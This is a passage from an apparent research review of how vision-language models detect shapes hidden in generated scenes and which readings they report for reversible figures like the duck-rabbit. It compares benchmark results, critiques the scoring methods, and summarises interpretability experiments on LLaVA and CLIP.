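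The filter helped less with other content. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37% to 68% on digits and from 17% to 49% on clothing. On strings of characters, its word error rate fell only from 90% to 76%, while people's was 32%. LLaVA scored 9% on hidden digits with or without the filter, and its detailed scores match those of a model that gives the same answer for every picture.

After training on hidden pictures, CLIP no longer needed the blur filter. Its accuracy on unfiltered animal images rose from 43% to 94%, and blurring the images then lowered it to 89%.

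### The effect of shrinking

Li and colleagues built HC-Bench, a set of 112 scenes, half hiding text and half hiding an object. They tested 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When they asked whether anything was hidden in the picture, no model found more than about 5% of the words or the objects. When they named the answer, for instance by asking whether the word "POLO" was in the image, the best result was still only 11%. Telling the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast did not help.

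After the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models scored 91 to 100%. The researchers also tried to imitate squinting by changing the brightness and contrast of one image, but this failed in almost every attempt. Squinting also blurs what a person sees, so this result does not conflict with the gains from the blur filter.

A later study, *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller gain from shrinking the images. It tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 84 of the same images. The model recognised 14 to 30% of the objects and 25 to 57% of the words, depending on the image size and the question. A weak model is unlikely to fully explain the smaller gain, because an earlier model of the same family and size scored 96% on objects and 100% on text in the original study.

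Different scoring probably explains part of the difference. Li and colleagues had people judge the answers and accepted a general category such as "face", while Liu and colleagues used automatic matching that sometimes required a specific name. The original procedure also included follow-up questions that named the answer, and it is unclear whether the scores after shrinking include correct answers to them. If they do, some of the near-perfect results show only that a model could confirm what it had been told.

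### Recovering the control image

Liu and colleagues also made a larger test of 6,000 scenes, with 50 objects and 50 four-letter strings hidden at three strengths. Half of the strings are real words. They compared shrinking with two other treatments. One shows the model the original picture together with three blurred versions. The other, ControlTrace, is a small network trained on 12,000 pairs of scenes and control images. It reconstructs the control image from the scene and passes it to the vision-language model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the weakest and strongest settings:

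| What the model saw | Objects, weak | Objects, strong | Words, weak | Words, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 1% | 12% | 0% | 7% |
| Scene shrunk to 40 pixels wide | 3% | 37% | 9% | 83% |
| Original and three blurred versions | 13% | 47% | 18% | 92% |
| Reconstructed control image | 45% | 70% | 28% | 82% |

Accuracy on the weakly hidden objects depended strongly on the amount of blur. It was 2% with $\sigma = 4$, 11% with 8, 15% with 16, 5% with 24 and 2% with 48. This pattern is expected from the formula, since too little blur leaves the scenery and too much removes the object.

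ControlTrace's success shows that even the weak scenes contain enough information to identify many of the objects, and that the same model can name them once the scenery is removed. But part of what the network learned is specific to the tool that hid the shapes. On scenes made with a different control module, its output led to the right answer in only 5% of cases, while blurring led to it in 23%.

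When Liu and colleagues replaced words with anagrams, accuracy fell by 35 percentage points for shrunken scenes and by 32 for ControlTrace. The models were probably using familiar words to fill in faint letters, although rearranging the letters also changes the shape of the whole string.

Because a model can also report shapes that are not there, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with "none" as a permitted answer and added pictures with no hidden shapes. ControlTrace led to the right answer for 36% of the weakly hidden objects, but also to a false report on 5% of 10,000 ordinary photographs. For shrinking, these rates were under 1% and 11%.

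At these error rates, most of ControlTrace's reports would be false if hidden objects were rare. In a collection of 10,000 pictures of which 100 hid an object, it would find about 36 of the hidden objects and produce about 520 false reports. Automated content moderation filters can also miss words and symbols hidden in ordinary-looking scenes.

### Hidden animals in GestaltBench

The GestaltBench test by Pu and colleagues has 2,813 images in 12 families, including hidden words, shadows that complete a phrase, and pictures made of typed characters. To make the 576 images in the hidden-animal family, the researchers took two pictures each of birds, cats, dogs, mice, pigs and sheep, and hid each picture in 16 scenes, such as a harbour, a laboratory and a snowy mountain, at three levels of blending.

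Pu and colleagues told the models in the prompt that elements of the scene formed an animal, suggested viewing the image as if from a distance or while squinting, and asked which animal it was. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the models received no task-specific hints, but the prompts they print contain some. Each model answered once and could not use tools.

| | Hidden animals named |
|---|---|
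| People | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.03% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.95% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 2.95% |
| LLaVA-Next-110B | 2.43% |
| GPT-4o | 1.56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.39% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.69% |

Between 91 and 99% of the models' descriptions matched the style of the scene. The models therefore processed the pictures and described them well, but they left out the animal or named the wrong one.

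All 11 models scored far below the 16.7% that answering "cat" every time would earn, given that the six kinds of animal appear equally often. The models were not told which six animals were possible, but their low scores show that their answers were not even informed guesses. The scoring accepted the animal's name anywhere in the response, so a model that listed all six animals for every picture would have scored 100%.

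The human score comes from seven people who each answered five hidden-animal questions, so 80% means 28 correct answers out of 35. With so few people, the true average could easily be ten points higher or lower, but no plausible error would bring it near 5%.

In a second experiment, Pu and colleagues showed grids of nine pictures and asked for every picture that contained a given target. People selected exactly the right set in 32% of the hidden-animal trials, and the three models tested never did. The human score is well below 80% partly because one mistake fails the whole trial. A person who judged each picture correctly 88% of the time would get all nine right in only about 32% of trials.

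### What counts as a failure

GestaltBench uses designated-label accuracy, so "a harbour" is scored as wrong when the harbour hides a pig. Describing the harbour does not answer the question, because the prompt asked for an animal and explained how the scene formed it. If naming the scene also counted, every model would score above 90%.

The tests differ in how much they give away:

| Test | What the model was told | Best score on unaltered scenes | People |
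|---|---|---|---|
| IllusionBench | A shape is present; list of shapes and scenes | 10–30% for most models | 96–97% |
| Illusory VQA, animals | Ten animals and "no illusion" as possible answers | 43% | 93% |
| HC-Bench | Asked if anything is hidden, then given the answer | 5%, then 11% | not tested |
| GestaltBench, animals | An animal is present; no list | 5% | 80% |

GPT-4o identified 35% of the hidden animals in Illusory VQA and under 2% in GestaltBench. The short list of possible answers in Illusory VQA must have helped, but the two tests also hid different pictures at different strengths. A model's score on one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to its score on another.

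People also had an advantage that the scores don't show. Unless a test fixes the viewing distance and time, a person can squint, lean back or look again, each of which works somewhat like the filters that helped the models. A fairer comparison would either show people each picture briefly at a fixed size or let the models change the picture.

### Why models miss the shape

Fine detail probably outweighs the larger shape, much as texture outweighs form in a network with low shape bias. The gains from blurring support this, and so does another family in GestaltBench. Pu and colleagues turned animal photographs into sparse black and white patches, removing most of the surface detail. The models recognised 54 to 88% of these animals, and people recognised 71%. Six of the 11 models did better on the patches than on ordinary photographs, although the test used only 306 patch pictures that had passed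 a human check. These models can evidently recognise an animal from fragments when there is no competing scene.

Pictures built from typed characters were much harder for most models. GLM-5V-Turbo recognised 88% of the animals made of patches and none of those made of characters. It described one cow as a portrait of a person. That picture had no competing scene, but it had a lot of fine detail.

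Li and colleagues offer a related explanation based on resolution. A vision-language model converts an image into a sequence of units called tokens. Li and colleagues found about 1,000 repeated tokens for a full-size picture but only about ten for a shrunken one, and they argue that this repetition masks the hidden content. However, a smaller picture usually produces fewer tokens overall, so the number of repeats would fall even if repetition were not the cause.

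Blurring tests that idea better because it can remove detail without making the picture smaller. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a full-size picture blurred with $\sigma = 8$ led to the right object in 35% of cases across all three strengths, compared with 19% for a picture 40 pixels wide. So fine detail seems to be a bigger obstacle than the number of tokens.

The HC-Bench results make it unlikely that the models generally detect the shape but don't report it, since most models still missed the content when the question named it. In Illusory VQA, the models chose from a list of labels, and blurring the images still changed their answers. This is weaker evidence because blurring also removes much of the scene, which leaves less to compete with the hidden object.

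The CLIP experiment in IllusionBench offers some evidence on whether a model's internal signals contain the shape when it processes the unaltered scene. A final layer trained on the existing features reached 22% accuracy, well above the 6% expected from guessing among 16 classes but far below the 73% reached by retraining the whole image network. CLIP's original features therefore held some information about the shape, but not in a form that a simple layer could use well. A newer model's features may hold more, as Qwen3.5-9B's did for the blended photographs used by Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, though those may be an easier case than a shape made of houses and trees.

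Training data is the other likely cause. Ordinary photographs rarely contain a second object formed by the layout of the first, so training rarely rewards a model for detecting one. CLIP improved after further training in both IllusionBench and Illusory VQA, which shows that this kind of network can learn the task. But in each case the training and test pictures came from the same kind of generator, and ControlTrace's poor results with a different control module suggest that some of this learning may be specific to the tool that made the pictures.

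Older classifiers also seem to have lacked a more basic ability to group simple elements as people do. *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks* (Biscione and Bowers, 2022) tested 16 networks for this ability. The tests started with two images that differed only in the position of one dot, then added the same extra dots to both. People often find the new pair easier to tell apart because the dots now form a line in only one image. The researchers measured whether each network's internal responses to the two images also became more different.

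The convolutional networks showed the effect, but only at the output. With more complex figures, most networks showed it for only a few sets, again only at the latest stage. To find a cat made of houses, a network has to group the pale walls before it can recognise their outline. If grouping happens only at the last step, no later step can use the result. These networks were mostly image classifiers trained on ImageNet, so the findings may not apply to current vision-language models.

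Competing scenery cannot explain every failure. VisFactor also includes three tests that use incomplete or obscured pictures, each with only one thing to recognise. GPT-5.5 scored between 5 and 13% on these tests, and the students scored between 55 and 77%. Models that have trouble recognising a single degraded object will probably also have trouble when a scene breaks up its outline.

### Newer models and altered pictures

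OpenAI's newer models did much better on the psychologists' tests but not on the hidden animals. GPT-4o scored 15% on Hidden Patterns and GPT-5.5 scored 70%, but on GestaltBench's animals they scored 1.6% and 1.4%. Averaged over all 12 GestaltBench families, GPT-4o scored 21.6%, GPT-5.1 scored 22.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 15.6%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 21.9%, slightly above 2.5 Flash's 19.0%, but it named the same share of hidden animals.

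The test conditions may explain part of this contrast. Huang and colleagues gave reasoning models a high thinking budget, whereas Pu and colleagues limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Extra reasoning could help a model check a pattern line by line, but it would probably help less with an animal the model had never picked out from the scenery. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models than GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so these scores do not show how well their current models perform.

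A model that can run code could blur or shrink the picture, which none of the models in GestaltBench could do. The filter results suggest that this would help a great deal with strongly hidden content, but the model would have to try the right treatment and then recognise which result to trust. When Liu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about seven versions of each scene, including the original, at least one of its answers was right for 45% of the hidden objects, but its most common answer was right for only 19%.

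## Reversible figures: which reading a model reports, and where inside it the choice is made

In a reversible figure such as the duck-rabbit, every line is visible and belongs to both animals, so there is no scenery that could interfere with recognizing the rabbit. A model that answers only "duck" has left out a correct label. Researchers have studied which label vision-language models give for such figures and what happens inside the models before they give it.

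### Which reading the models report

Panagopoulou and colleagues collected 29 reversible figures, including several versions each of the duck-rabbit, Rubin's vase, the Necker cube and the drawing of a young or old woman. They altered the brightness, tint, resolution or rotation of each figure in 121 ways. They tested twelve models from six families and turned each model's scores for the two candidate labels into probabilities that sum to one. The table shows the average probability across models for one reading of each figure, first with the original labels and then with synonyms. The last column shows how often three students saw that reading first.

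| Figure and reading | Models, original labels | Models, synonyms | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin's vase: two faces | 64% | 69% | 89% |
| Necker cube: seen from above | 62% | 54% | 11% |
| Duck-rabbit: duck | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Young or old woman: young | 51% | 78% | 100% |
| Raven and bear: bird | 61% | 56% | 33% |
| Stairs: upright | 64% | 40% | 33% |
| Beggar or grimacing face: face | 26% | 94% | 0% |

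Most individual models clearly favoured one reading, but not always the same one, so the averages make the models look more evenly split than they were. Two versions of the model BLIP-2, with the same image encoder and image-text training but different language models, had almost opposite preferences for some figures. Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that the language model plays a major part in the choice.

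They describe the effect of synonyms as generally mild, apart from the beggar. That seems to understate it, since the average for "young" rose by 27 points and the preferred reading of the stairs reversed. Much of the measured preference must therefore be a preference for certain words. The models also kept similar preferences when a strong tint turned the image into a single colour.

A tester could correct for this by comparing each figure with a blank image:

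$$\ln\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{figure})}{p(\text{rabbit}\mid\text{figure})} - \ln\frac{p(\text{duck}\mid\text{blank})}{p(\text{rabbit}\mid\text{blank})}$$

If a model gives "duck" a probability of 80% for the duck-rabbit and 70% for a blank page, the difference in log-odds is 0.54. A model that gives "duck" and "rabbit" 50% each for a blank page would get the same difference by giving "duck" 63% for the duck-rabbit.

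Weaker tints and changes in brightness or resolution made little difference to most models. Rotation mattered more, and it affected the duck-rabbit and Rubin's vase in similar ways across models. The three versions of CLIP were the most sensitive to image changes. They also gave identical probabilities, although they differ in design or training data. The researchers attribute the identical results to the shared architecture, but separately trained networks almost never agree exactly, so a mistake in loading the models seems more likely.

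The researchers found little agreement between the models and the students. Three students are too few to settle this, and their answers for the Necker cube are odd, since the paper mentions that people's habit of seeing cubes from above shapes their first reading. A more convincing comparison uses an earlier experiment by Takashima and colleagues, in which 70 people saw eight versions of Rubin's vase. They favoured the faces when the two profiles had different surfaces, and the vase when the faces merged into a continuous background. The models also favoured the faces when the surfaces differed, but they still did so when the profiles matched, and they never favoured the vase.

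When the models wrote free descriptions, most mentioned one reading or neither. One exception was a BLIP-2 model that described the raven and bear as "a crow and a bear in a circle".

AmbiBench, a newer benchmark by Ma and colleagues, has 2,238 ambiguous images. According to its dataset page, *AmbiBench Metadata*, these include camouflage, colour and motion illusions as well as reversible figures. The reference answer for a reversible figure can list both readings, such as "duck; rabbit", so a tester can measure how often a model reports both.

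### Recognising a picture or remembering it

The duck-rabbit is common on the web, usually with a caption that explains it. A model that names both animals may have recognised a famous picture and repeated what people write about it. Its both-label recovery would then be perfect even if it found no evidence of a rabbit in the drawing itself.

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) tested for this with look-alikes of ten well-known illusions. In one, two lines that look unequal really are unequal. The look-alike of the duck-rabbit is an ordinary duck, with the question "Is this the head of a rabbit, or the head of a duck?" Ullman gave eight models the illusions, the look-alikes and some simpler control pictures. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro were the best at recognising the real illusions, but they also reported illusions in most of the look-alikes, and in nearly all of them when the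 prompt began "In the following visual illusion".

Ullman suspects the models match a picture to similar ones from training. The question may also have contributed, because people rarely ask whether an ordinary duck is a rabbit unless they have the famous drawing in mind. The three models reported illusions even in some of the simple controls, which fits either explanation.

Later work found the same problem. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025) found that models gave the same answers for genuine illusions and for fakes with a similar layout. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, report that models overwhelmingly treat classic illusions as real even in altered images. To counter this, they let a model draw lines on the picture, crop it and compare parts side by side. These tests mostly concern properties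 such as length and colour, which have one right answer, but the same reliance on memory could affect how models read the duck-rabbit.

### Figures that change when they turn

Newly generated figures reduce the problem, because no model can have read about them. *Visual Anagrams* (2023) introduced a way to make pictures that show one thing upright and another when rotated. It uses a diffusion model, the same kind of generator as Stable Diffusion. At every step the model estimates the noise in the picture twice, once for each orientation, with a different prompt each time. For a picture $x$ and a rotation $R$, the combined estimate is

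$$\hat\epsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\epsilon(x, \text{"duck"}) + R^{-1}\epsilon(Rx, \text{"rabbit"})\right]$$

where $R^{-1}$ turns the second estimate back so that the two line up. Removing this noise makes the upright picture more like a duck and the rotated picture more like a rabbit.

Takatsuki and colleagues used this method to make 100 candidate figures that switch from one animal to the other when given a quarter turn. They kept the 50 in which another model, GPT-5-nano, named the intended animal at least four times out of five in each orientation. For every figure they also made a drawing in the same style of a duck and a rabbit side by side, and two more that each showed only one of the animals.

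The researchers tested these pictures and a standard duck-rabbit on five models from the LLaVA family. A LLaVA model uses an image encoder from CLIP to turn each small patch of the picture into a token, which is a list of numbers. A language model then processes these tokens together with the words of the prompt. They asked each model to list every animal in the image, started its answer with "I see a", and recorded the probabilities of the possible next words.

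All five models favoured the duck for the standard figure, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more likely. Between 40 and 44 of the 50 generated figures, depending on the model, also had a clear point in the rotation where the favoured reading switched. The researchers located this point by fitting a curve, much as psychologists do for a series of images that runs from duck to rabbit. The side-by-side drawings showed no such reversal.

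The generated figures may not be ambiguous at the switching point. The researchers used GPT-5-nano to check only the two end positions, and they did not ask people about the angles in between. A figure turned halfway might look like both animals, or like a poor drawing of either. The standard duck-rabbit doesn't have this weakness, and the results for the two kinds of figure were similar, which makes the problem less of a concern.

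Takatsuki and colleagues also moved a red circle across the standard figure. "Rabbit" became more likely when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth, and "duck" when it was near the duck's beak. This resembles Hsu and Chen's maps of where people look when they report each animal. But it doesn't show that the circle works as gaze does, because when Wolf and colleagues told people where to look, the effect on the duck-rabbit was weak. The circle's effect also varied among four models outside the LLaVA family, and for two of them it did not clearly follow the positions of the mouth and beak.

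Verbal hints also influenced the answer. "It starts with 'r'" made "rabbit" more likely, while hints about meaning, such as "It's terrestrial", had a weaker effect. "It's Easter" also made "rabbit" more likely, as the season apparently does in people, but "It's not Easter" did not make it less likely. Word association probably explains part of these results.

The drawings of single animals tested whether a spelling hint could make a model name an animal without visual evidence for it. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, spelling hints raised the hinted animal's probability to 23–43% on the ambiguous figures, but to only 3–5% on drawings of the other animal. When the picture showed only a rabbit and the hint was "It starts with 'd'", the model shifted towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" rather than "duck". The hint therefore needed some support from the picture to produce the second reading.

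### One animal or two

To find out whether a model would name both animals, the researchers used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable continuations as the model writes a sentence. They kept eight, grouped them by how many animals each named, and added up the probabilities in each group. They also asked the models how many objects were in the picture. The table gives the range over the five LLaVA models.

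| Picture | Probability of answering "1" | Share of answers naming several animals |
|---|---|---|
| Standard duck-rabbit | 88–99% | 0–7% |
| Generated figures at the switching point | 88–99% | 0–12% |
| Duck and rabbit side by side | 0–3% | 98–100% |
| Raven and bear, three of the models | 18–60% | 43–51% |
| Raven and bear, the other two models | 84–94% | 0% |

For the standard duck-rabbit, even when the researchers started the answer with "I see a rabbit", the models were more likely to end the sentence there than to go on to mention a bird.

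The raven and the bear share a border in a black-and-white disc, but each has its own area, so it is reasonable to count them as two things. The models that counted two often named both animals. The duck and the rabbit take up the same area, so "one animal" is a fair description. Takatsuki and colleagues therefore suggest that a model's object count may influence whether it names one reading or both.

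Adding "There are two animals" to the prompt raised the share of answers naming several animals to between 37% and 56% for the two LLaVA-1.5 models. It had a smaller effect on some of the others and almost none on three of the four models from outside the family. Naming one animal is thus partly a default that the prompt can change. But the count includes answers with any two different animals, such as "a rabbit and a cat", so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that a model named both animals in the figure more often.

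### Following the two readings through LLaVA

A model's output doesn't show whether the rabbit was absent from its internal signals or present but outweighed. Takatsuki and colleagues investigated this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using several techniques from language model interpretability research.

The model processes the prompt in a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to a running list of numbers for every position in the text, and the model computes the next word's score from the final list. Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for a word $w$ is

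$$o_w = u_w \cdot \left(x_0 + \sum_l (a_l + m_l)\right)$$

where $x_0$ is the starting list, $a_l$ is what layer $l$ adds by copying information from other positions (attention), $m_l$ is what it adds by further processing at the same position, and $u_w$ is a fixed list of numbers for the word. Because the score is a sum, the researchers could calculate how much each layer contributes to "bird" and to "rabbit".

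Both scores rose sharply from about layer 20 and competed until the output. Between layers 20 and 26, much of the increase came from attention heads, which copy information from the image tokens. Some heads drew on parts of the drawing that support the bird reading, and others on parts that support the rabbit.

The logit lens treats an image token in the middle of the model as if it were the final output and reads off the most probable word. Some patches gave "bird" and others "rabbit". Unlike an ordinary heat map, this shows which reading a patch supports. When the researchers replaced the "bird" tokens with zeros, the probability of "bird" fell almost to zero, and the same happened with "rabbit". The model was therefore using these tokens for its answer.

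Rotating the figure or adding the red circle shifted the balance between bird patches and rabbit patches, and the answer roughly followed that balance. Changes to the picture therefore seem to affect the answer by altering the visual evidence that reaches the language model.

Verbal hints worked differently, mostly through the model's processing of the text. The researchers used activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which matter. They ran the model with a useful hint and with a useless one, "It starts with 'x'", and then swapped only the signals that determine which image patches the text attends to. The swap accounted for about 3% of the hint's effect, although the researchers had expected a hint to make the model pay more attention to the patches that fit it. Within the text processing, information about the hint reached the final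 position mainly in layers 15 to 20.

Activation patching also gave some support to the idea about counting. The researchers copied single image tokens from a side-by-side drawing into a run on the matching ambiguous figure. A few tokens made the model more likely both to answer "2" when asked for the number of objects and to continue a list with "and". Most of these were not the patches that read as "bird" or "rabbit".

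This link is real, but it doesn't show that the count causes the model to name only one animal. A token from a picture of two animals may carry the information that another animal is nearby. That would raise both the count and the chance of "and", without either affecting the other. In one of the other LLaVA models, some tokens changed the list but hardly changed the count, so counting can't be the whole explanation.

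### Separate features for each reading

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, looked for the two readings at an earlier point, inside the CLIP encoder of LLaVA-1.6-7B. Agate used 83 figures, nearly all from Panagopoulou and colleagues' set and AmbiBench, and generated 40 captions for each. One reading clearly dominated the captions for 38 figures. For ten others, at least 95% of the captions mentioned neither reading. Captions for the Necker cube, for example, described it only as a drawing of a cube.

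When Agate asked "Is this an X or a Y?" about those ten figures, the model always picked one. Agate takes this as evidence that the information was available all along. But the model would probably pick one for a blank page too, so this is weak evidence that it got the information from the picture.

The internal test is more direct. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the encoder's numbers for a patch as a sum of a few learned patterns, or features:

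$$x \approx b + \sum_{k} z_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the pattern for feature $k$, $z_k$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Agate's version had 65,536 features but allowed only 32 to be active in any patch. Each patch must therefore be represented by a small number of features, and these often correspond to something recognisable.

Agate then compared pictures of ducks alone with pictures of rabbits alone and selected the 15 features that best indicated each animal. The same method produced sets of 15 features for the other figures. If both sets were active for an ambiguous figure, the encoder had presumably registered both readings.

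| Figure | Both sets active |
|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 |
| Young or old woman | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 |
| Face or vase | 7 of 16 |
| Stairs | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 50 of 69 |

The total of 72% is weaker evidence than it looks because of how Agate defined "active". Rabbit features counted as active if they exceeded their median level on pictures of ducks alone, a level that about half of those pictures exceed by definition. Nearly all of those pictures would also pass the test for duck features, so roughly half would count as containing both animals. Against that baseline, 7 of 16 for the face or vase is no evidence that both readings are active. The duck-rabbit result is much stronger, although several of the 12 pictures are probably versions of the same drawing.

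Agate also tested whether these features affect the caption. Steering adds the average pattern of a feature set, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to every patch before the language model receives it. The table compares captions without steering and at the lowest and highest strengths.

| Steering towards | No steering | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit, in the duck-rabbit | at most 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
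| Face, in hidden-face pictures | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Background, in hidden-face pictures | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Young woman | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Old woman | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

With steering, the model captioned a third of the duck-rabbits as rabbits, at least three more than without it. Agate generated only one caption per picture at each steering strength and did not compare the results with steering in random directions. The effect is plausible, but the evidence for it consists of very few captions.

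Agate takes the failure with the young or old woman as a sign that the language model did not report a reading that the encoder had supplied. A simpler explanation is that the captions leave out her age. "A drawing of a woman" is true of both readings, and Panagopoulou and colleagues found that few models mention her age at all. With the strongest steering, captions began to mention long eyelashes and a feathery hair accessory, so the added signal did reach the language model. Agate could have tested whether the signal changed the reading by asking the model "Is this woman young or old?" with the steering on.

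### Where the choice is made

Agate concludes that the choice between readings happens after the vision part of the model. Takatsuki and colleagues' results partly support this, since evidence for both animals reached the language model and both words were still competing in its last layers. But rotating the picture changed the answer by changing the image tokens, and Agate's own steering switched some answers from duck to rabbit by altering the encoder's output.

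These findings are consistent with each other if the encoder influences which reading the model reports without discarding the other. Suppose it passes on 30 patches that look like a duck and 20 that look like a rabbit. The language model has to name one animal first. Without a hint, that will usually be the duck, and the model usually stops there. A hint could still lead it to name the rabbit, because the rabbit patches were passed on too.

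Ta and colleagues attribute more to the vision part of the model. They think repeated answers lack variety because the visual embeddings, the numbers that represent the image, are overconfident. But each of their test questions had only one correct answer, so the embeddings may have been less likely to represent two readings than they would be for a duck-rabbit.

A network without a language model can also leave two interpretations unresolved until a late layer. Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, studied BEiT, a vision transformer trained to fill in missing patches of images. They showed it 10,000 arrowhead shapes with the notch covered up. BEiT could restore the notch or fill it in to make a triangle, and usually made a triangle. Its internal signals favoured neither option on average until the last layer, where they shifted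 towards the triangle.

One attention head in the first layer slightly but consistently biased BEiT towards the triangle. When Arnold and Gröbner reduced the head's output to 30%, BEiT tended to restore the notch instead. A choice that appears only in the last layer can therefore depend on a small bias from the first, which makes it hard to trace the choice to one place in the network. This test differs from a duck-rabbit, however, because the covered notch is missing from the input, while all the lines of a duck-rabbit are visible.

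Agate reports that Ma and colleagues also amplified the attention heads they associated with switching between readings, which raised the accuracy of a small model, InternVL3-2B, on AmbiBench from 29% to 42%.

### Plain classifiers and larger systems

The detailed evidence about the duck-rabbit comes from small LLaVA models that share a type of CLIP encoder. Takatsuki and colleagues tested four other models, which also mostly named one animal, but did not examine their internal signals.

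An ImageNet classifier has no prompt, list to continue or object count to report. Karjauv's cell-by-cell scoring could show whether the cells around the bill score higher for a duck while others score higher for a rabbit. If they do, averaging over the cells would be what keeps the second label out of the result. If every cell scores higher for the duck, the network has probably lost the rabbit reading earlier, while mixing information between cells.

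Generated figures would suit such a test well, since they can show any pair of the classifier's classes. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) already provides 72 pairs of pictures from nine animal classes, with answers from people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. Participants saw each picture on its own and had to give one animal as their answer, so the test measures recognition of each version rather than how people or models handle an orientation that fits both.

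Larger systems raise the opposite problem, because they can do more than these experiments allow for. They are more likely to recognise the duck-rabbit as a famous illusion, which none of Takatsuki and colleagues' models did when asked for a description. Some can also gather new evidence for the second reading by cropping or zooming in on the picture while answering. A model that examined first the duck's beak and then the rabbit's mouth might name both animals for reasons that the LLaVA experiments can't reveal.

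### Scoring a label that the model encodes but does not report

When a model leaves out a correct label, a tester who sees only the answer can't tell whether the model lacked evidence for that label or had it and reported something else. Hints can help the tester find out, even without access to the model's internal signals. If "It starts with 'r'" leads the model to answer "rabbit" for the duck-rabbit but not for a plain duck, the model had some evidence for the rabbit that it did not report before the hint.

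Internal evidence needs similar controls. A feature that is active for the duck-rabbit is weak evidence if it is just as active for an ordinary duck, and even a reliable feature may have no effect on the answer. The strongest evidence comes from an intervention, such as removing the rabbit patches and finding that the model becomes much less likely to answer "rabbit". Internal evidence should not count toward the model's both-label recovery, which measures what the model reports. It belongs in a separate result, because a user who needs to know about the rabbit does not benefit from a signal that has no effect on the answer.

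The question also has to allow for the second label. "List every animal in the image" works for a horse with a penguin inside it, because naming only one animal leaves the list incomplete. A duck-rabbit arguably contains one animal that could be either, so "a duck" may be a complete answer. *Looking Beyond the One* (Chen, Zou and colleagues) defines a visual question as ambiguous when several distinct regions of the image each support a valid answer. That definition covers two animals in separate places but not two readings of the same lines. For a reversible figure, a better request would be "List every animal that this drawing could show". A plain duck would serve as a control to catch models that add a rabbit to every duck.
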